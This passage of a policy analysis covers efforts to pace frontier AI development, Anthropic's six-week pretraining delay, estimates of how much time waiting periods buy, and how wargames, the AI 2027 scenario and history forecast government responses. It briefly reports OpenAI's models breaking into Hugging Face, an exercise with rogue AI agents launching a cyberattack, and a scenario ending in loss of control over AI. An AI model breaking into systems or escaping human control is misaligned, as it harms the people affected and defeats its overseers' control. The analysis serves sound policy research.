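Slowing is now better for each developer whatever the other does. With these payoffs, any fine above 1 point would be enough, as long as the government reliably catches offenders. But an American law can't fine a company in Beijing, so the original dilemma would remain between the two countries.

Verification works differently, by letting each side make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose the developers play the game every month until the race is decided, and each will race for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 a month instead of 3 until the other side notices, and 1 a month afterwards. If d is the chance that the race is still undecided a month later, and cheating goes unnoticed for k months, honesty pays when

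dᵏ ≥ ⅓

| Chance that the race is still undecided a month later | Longest delay in detection that keeps both sides honest |
|---|---|
| 95% | 21 months |
| 80% | 5 months |
| 50% | 1.6 months |

If inspectors take a year to find a hidden training run, they are useless in a fast race, though good enough in a slow one. The calculation also omits any prize for winning, which would make cheating even more tempting. If AI soon becomes able to build its own successors, verification will have to work much faster, and there will be less time to set it up. This is probably the best argument for developing the tools now, as the employees asked, even for someone who doesn't want to slow down yet.

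Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development. Within the United States they could work quickly because they would see a training run as it started, but nobody has proposed embedding METR's staff at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### What developers had done by December

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he described several steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

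Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account of the delay. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

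One reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, which is plausible. The embedded evaluators could also check.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help make future ones more capable.

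Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic under terms that the company announced in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The White House accord may have encouraged such arrangements, but both companies had promised them more than two weeks before they signed the accord.

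OpenAI's other steps mostly followed problems with particular models. It paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, added safety tests before releasing Astra and dropped a later Astra model in September. Altman also put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This was a limited sacrifice, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Google and xAI had done less in public. Both signed the accord, but neither appears to have announced a waiting period or a delayed training run.

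### Did releases slow?

There is little sign of a slowdown in model releases. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released 16 major models in 2025, by Andrews and Farboodi's count, or one every 23 days. At that rate they would have released three or four in the 12 weeks after Amodei's September essay, and they released at least three. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in an independent ranking in October, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

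There were too few releases to detect a modest slowdown, and developers had begun work on these models long before September. If developers delayed pretraining in November, the effect on releases would not appear until 2027.

Release dates are also a poor measure of how fast developers improve the models they use themselves, which is what worried the employees. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back releases can even be harmful, because if a company keeps improving its internal models while the public uses old ones, fewer people understand what AI can do and the company gains power over everyone else. Pacing in Amodei's sense could therefore succeed without any change in release dates, and slower releases could hide faster competition between developers.

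### How much time the measures buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of the 14-day wait and of the longer wait Amodei wants the law to require. The longer wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. His estimates are medians from the group's model of AI progress.

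| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain and somewhat generous. The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. For the six-week delay to pretraining, the estimate from the group's model was only two or three days, because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

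Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, and that no progress would happen during the 14-day wait for each one. The six waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days.

The true figure is probably lower, because researchers keep working with the previous model during a wait. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they get as much done in 14 days with the old one as in 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only 2.3 days, or two weeks over six generations. If each model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days each time, or six weeks altogether. A waiting period therefore slows research only a little when models improve in small steps and more when they improve in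 large ones, which is when a delay is more useful.

### Is pacing at home enough?

Amodei argues that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, so a moderate amount of extra time, used well, can greatly reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. A waiting period would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. The government would also control the pace of frontier development, and Amodei favors letting it block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

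He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, since AI could bring great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He thinks Anthropic influences other developers because it is among the leaders. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The rapid spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI fits this account well.

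Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead also makes its rivals race. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade if the safety practices those rivals copy from the leader are still inadequate.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for research, but he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and he puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Slowing down at home therefore can't provide the time he wants unless the lead grows or China slows too. He hopes to lengthen the lead with tighter chip controls, and better security might help by preventing China from stealing a finished model. He also wants agreements with China, starting with a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, then joint testing standards, and then a speed limit on self-improvement. He compares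 the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

### The case for an international pause

The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system. No American lead is that long, so China has to be part of any solution. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

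This plan has the advantage of testing whether China would agree. The American government has so far turned down a joint effort without finding out. If China refuses, the plan would give up part of the lead, but negotiators could limit the loss by setting a deadline. Lifland also prefers to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. Such a cap should be easier to enforce than Amodei's thresholds, because inspectors can count chips without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

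Häggström goes further and thinks Anthropic should stop now, whatever anyone else does. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without demanding guarantees from competitors. He compares Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he decided that slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

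Roger Dearnaley gave the best short reply in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the race and a 60% chance without it, stopping alone makes everyone less safe. But supporters of a unilateral stop expect it to change what others do by raising public awareness. If a general slowdown had, say, a 95% chance of going well, stopping would be the better choice whenever it had more than about a 57% chance of causing one. That seems too much to expect from one company's example, given how Trump responded in September. The required chance would be much lower for someone who thinks Anthropic's presence makes less difference.

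### Would slowing hand the lead to China?

The administration's strongest point is that nobody can yet verify a promise from Beijing to slow down. Chinese developers are several months behind, and their government has announced no plan to slow down. If advanced AI determines which country is more powerful, a voluntary delay would help a rival that has offered nothing in return.

This is a good argument against slowing down by more than the lead, which Amodei also opposes. It is much weaker against a delay of six weeks, or a wait of 60 to 90 days that pushes back automated research by about two months. The disagreement is over whether to keep a lead or use it up on safety work. Trump says the feared disasters won't happen, and if he is right, slowing down to prevent them would gain nothing.

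### Do the calls serve the leading companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some basis. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for evaluators, audits and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. A waiting period that applied to everyone would keep the leaders ahead for longer. Anthropic could also present itself to customers, recruits and regulators as the responsible developer while it was preparing to sell shares.

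Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain that way. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, although large companies usually prefer one national rule that overrides stricter state ones. He also opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by showing they followed the regulations. Musk's support doesn't fit easily either. His company is behind the leaders and would have reason to fear rules that protected them, although he might welcome a chance to catch up.

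Motives matter less if the proposals are good. Sacks's own test was whether the companies would slow down without a law, and by December Anthropic had met a small part of it. The six-week delay may be costly, but the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the government to require, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

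## How well exercises, scenarios and history predict the response

A convincing claim of AGI, or of AI that builds its own successors, could provoke a much stronger response than any claim made by December 2026. People have tried to predict that response by acting out the aftermath, writing detailed scenarios and looking for precedents.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise about rival American and Chinese AGI projects, is part of a series. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Each run lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players. The players, who have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, act as the president's senior security advisers and have to recommend a response to a sudden crisis.

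Predd and colleagues report that participants in Two Moonshots had to decide how far to trust China's 12-month timetable and the American company's claim that it had reached AGI. The participants also debated what was holding AI companies back and how exactly the United States would suffer if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

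That request looks sensible, since no federal agency had a clear duty to judge Brockman's claim in September 2026.

The exercise was less useful as a forecast. The main lessons that Predd and colleagues published in October 2025 concern helping American companies, countering China or reaching an understanding with it. None of them covers an order like the Commerce Department's, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models eight months later. An exercise shows only how people respond to the situation its designers chose. In this one, the company was asking officials for help, whereas Anthropic was selling something that worried them, which probably explains the omission.

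Another scenario came closer to a real event. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a far smaller incident. The visible response in Washington was a planned briefing and, by September, a Senate investigation. The exercise doesn't show whether its participants would have reacted as mildly to an attack on one company.

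Participants in an exercise also can't ignore the milestone, because they have come to discuss it. In 2026, however, real officials usually ignored claims that involved no immediate threat. There may not even be a distinct "day after" a milestone. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting of experts and policymakers, including two members of Congress, who broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI systems become more capable and don't depend on a single milestone.

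Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises do better when judged as preparation than as prediction. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, recommends better biological surveillance and early warning. A government could use both even if nothing like the scenario ever happened.

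### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that covers years of competition instead of one crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, in public or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

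Some outcomes recurred:

- Companies almost always raced when their research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves.
- Companies usually sided with their own governments.
- Teams very often stole models or research secrets.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it.
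- No team that had built the most advanced AI delayed using it because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Some of these results partly reflect the game's rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and unsurprisingly, governments were usually too slow. After a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given some players the idea.

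The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they wrote the study with a colleague. They had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory for the rest. Players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments and companies. The finding that China tended to act more responsibly than the United States is therefore better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of how the Chinese government would act.

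The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss. Many already worried about AI safety and had nothing to lose outside the game by waiting, so if anything they should have been more cautious than real executives. But teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had no later turns in which to benefit from waiting. Real developers have sometimes held back. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI canceled an Astra release, although both models were far less powerful than the AI at the end of the game.

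Games like this are good at showing which incentives lead people towards conflict and which plans depend on trust that doesn't exist, but they can't provide probabilities. If the losing side attacks in ten games out of 40, that doesn't mean a real government would attack 25% of the time, because the same few people wrote the rules and judged the results in all 40.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

A written scenario has the advantage that anyone can check it later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, OpenBrain automates most of its own research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it loses control of its AI.

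Two of the predictions for late 2026 are a 30% rise in the stock market during the year and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington. The S&P 500 rose nearly 9% in the 52 weeks to 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *S&P 500 Gains Nearly 9% Over 52 Weeks*). That period doesn't quite match the calendar year, but if the gain since January was similar, the index would have to rise roughly another 19% in December to reach 30%. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes a September protest at a technology conference, which fits the prediction that people would protest, though not in the predicted city.

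The table scores these and other predictions about how people would respond to AI.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Events by 5 December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts nationalizing AI research and concentrating its chips at one site | Chinese developers still compete with one another | Wrong, on public evidence |
| Late 2026 | The stock market rises 30% in a year | The S&P 500 rose nearly 9% in 52 weeks | Wrong |
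| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Protesters rallied in San Francisco | Too early to say |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon hires the leading developer directly | The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 | Right, but it happened sooner |
| February 2027 | The developer shows officials a model it is withholding from the public, and they care most about its hacking ability | Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos by April 2026 | Right, ten months early |
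| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's model, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks | Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, not of stealing the model itself | Too early to say |
| May 2027 | Britain's AI Security Institute has no access to the best American model | The institute tested Mythos in April 2026 | Too early to say |
| July 2027 | Companies that are behind ask for rules to slow the leader | Leading companies called for slower progress in September 2026 | Too early to say |
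| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI, and people disagree about what it means | Brockman said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, and people disagreed about what he meant | Right, ten months early |
| August 2027 | American diplomats rebuff China's interest in AI arms control | The two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to cooperate on safety | Too early to say |
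| October 2027 | Congress subpoenas executives, and officials join a committee that helps run OpenBrain | The Senate was investigating OpenAI, but no such committee existed | Too early to say |

The two early successes are impressive, but they shouldn't count for much yet, because no prediction about 2027 can have failed already. The fair test uses the four predictions for 2026, of which one was right, two were wrong and one remains open. That is too small a sample to say whether Kokotajlo and his colleagues are good at predicting responses.

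The error about China is probably the most instructive. AI 2027 put its fictional DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, close to the American government's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek in May. It was roughly right about the size of the gap but wrong about how Beijing would respond. In the scenario, Chinese leaders decide they can no longer ignore the race to AGI, but in reality they seem to have been content to let several companies compete and to promote the use of AI throughout the economy.

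The scenario was wrong about the stock market partly because it misjudged which companies would profit. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario had the leading developer worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, which is much closer to the forecast than the market's 9% rise was to the predicted 30%. Investors expected AI developers to become enormously valuable, but they didn't expect most other companies to benefit as much.

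The AI Futures Project found in early 2026 that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while the scenario had its fictional leader, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead. This matters for predictions about government control because a president can take over the leading project more easily if there is only one.

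Scenarios can also affect what they describe. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. In February 2026 a small research firm, Citrini, published a story set in 2028 in which AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the story had helped cause that week's fall in share prices. A government that took a frightening scenario seriously might also prevent it, which would make the prediction wrong.

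### How leaders choose a precedent

Officials in a hurry may have no exercise or scenario to consult, but they can draw on history. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews to study how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He found that they used historical analogies to define the problem, judge the stakes and find a response. They then used the same analogies to judge whether that response would work, whether it was morally right and what might go wrong.

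The Korean War influenced them most. It led them to believe that American troops could save a southern ally from a communist north, but that pushing too hard would bring in China, as it had in 1950. Khong thinks this helps explain why President Johnson escalated gradually instead of attacking North Vietnam with full force.

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam's governments kept falling and many of its enemies were local guerrillas. He didn't persuade his colleagues. Khong argues that people choose precedents that they remember vividly and that look similar on the surface, then interpret new facts to fit.

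Khong argued that historical analogies shaped leaders' decisions and were not just used to justify them afterward. He noted that officials used the same analogies in private, and that the analogy with Korea explains the particular strategy they chose as well as the decision to fight. This is fairly persuasive, although officials also have to persuade each other in private.

The investor Marc Andreessen drew a superficial analogy in January 2025 when he called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In both cases a rival country surprised the United States, but Americans couldn't use Sputnik, whereas anyone could download R1.

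The precedent people choose can nearly determine the policy they favor. Someone who compares AGI to the atomic bomb will tend to favor a crash program, someone who thinks of Asilomar will favor a moratorium, and someone who thinks of cold fusion will want to wait for other laboratories to check the claim.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

Forecasters can avoid relying on a single precedent by collecting many similar cases, called a reference class, and counting how often each outcome occurred. RAND (2025) describes a workshop that instead used history to help people imagine routes to a good future, and unusual cases can be useful for that. Estimating probabilities requires typical cases, and famous milestones are often atypical because they may be famous partly for the response they provoked.

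Suppose an official wants to estimate the chance that a rival state will accelerate its own work within a year of a milestone. In this example, a state accelerates if its government starts or greatly expands a program in the same technology, at least partly in response to the milestone. The first five cases in the table come to mind easily, but the other seven include several that hardly anybody mentions in discussions of technological races.

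| Milestone | Rival | Response within a year | Accelerated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Soviet Union | Crash program | Yes |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | United States | Decision to build a hydrogen bomb | Yes |
| Sputnik, 1957 | United States | New agencies and more money for science | Yes |
| First person in space, April 1961 | United States | Kennedy proposes a Moon landing | Yes |
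| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | China | None that counts; the national plan took 16 months | No |
| Chinese atomic test, 1964 | India | Approval of research on nuclear explosives | Yes |
| American Moon landing, 1969 | Soviet Union | Shift towards space stations | No |
| Soviet probe lands on Venus and sends back data, 1970 | United States | No comparable crash program | No |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, 1997 | Russia | No known program | No |
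| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Other advanced countries | Limits on human cloning | No |
| Chinese quantum communications satellite, 2016 | United States | None that counts; a national quantum law took over two years | No |
| Gene-edited babies in China, 2018 | United States | Condemnation | No |

Four of the five famous cases led to acceleration, but only five of all 12 did. The estimate therefore falls from 80% to 42%.

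With so few cases, a simple percentage can be misleading. If three out of three states accelerated, it would be rash to conclude that the next one certainly will. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (number that accelerated + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

| Cases | Accelerated | Simple share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
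| Famous | 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% |
| All | 5 of 12 | 42% | 43% |
| Obvious military use | 4 of 4 | 100% | 83% |
| No obvious military use | 1 of 8 | 13% | 20% |

The correction can't fix a badly chosen list. Many milestones drew no response from any rival government, and adding 12 of them would reduce the simple share to 5 of 24, or 21%. The official should choose a rule for selecting milestones before looking at the responses, such as including every scientific or technical achievement that reached a certain newspaper's front page.

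Dividing the cases by military use is more informative than either total, but the four military cases all involve nuclear weapons or the rockets that could carry them, and all date from the two decades after 1945. An AI model that can break into defended networks shares an important feature with them, which is that it has a military use. Brockman's claim is harder to classify because he didn't say what AGI would let the United States do to anyone.

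A rival may also disbelieve a claim of AGI, whereas nobody seriously doubted most of these achievements for long. And governments expand technology programs for many reasons besides milestones. If China had a one-in-three chance of expanding its AI program in any given year, a 43% chance after a milestone would mean that the milestone added only about ten percentage points.

Despite these weaknesses, the exercise is useful because it keeps the official from treating acceleration as nearly inevitable. An estimate of 20% to 80% is very wide, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the 80% that the famous cases suggest.

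### Forecasts of government responses

Forecasters have paid more attention to what AI will be able to do than to how governments will respond. One exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leaves the prediction open because national-security agencies had become more involved but no such project existed. Events in 2026 count slightly against his prediction, since officials intervened over access to models but left the companies in charge of building them.

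Surveys about AI itself give some idea of how large forecasting errors can be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey from early 2025. According to AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best AI to score 88% on a well-known programming test by December, and it scored 81%. That forecast was close, but they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Predicting government responses is probably more like predicting revenue, since both depend on what large numbers of people decide to do.

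The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. It published 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, each covering roughly the next 12 months. Of these, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial successes. This rate is hard to judge because a forecaster can raise it by choosing easy questions.

Better forecasts of government behavior would need questions that specify a trigger, an action and a deadline. For example, if a frontier developer announces that its AI can do all of the company's research without human help, will the US government restrict access to that AI within 90 days? Forecasters could answer before the announcement, and officials could see which responses informed people considered likely. But a question that depends on an announcement may stay unresolved for years, which gives forecasters little reason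 to spend time on it.
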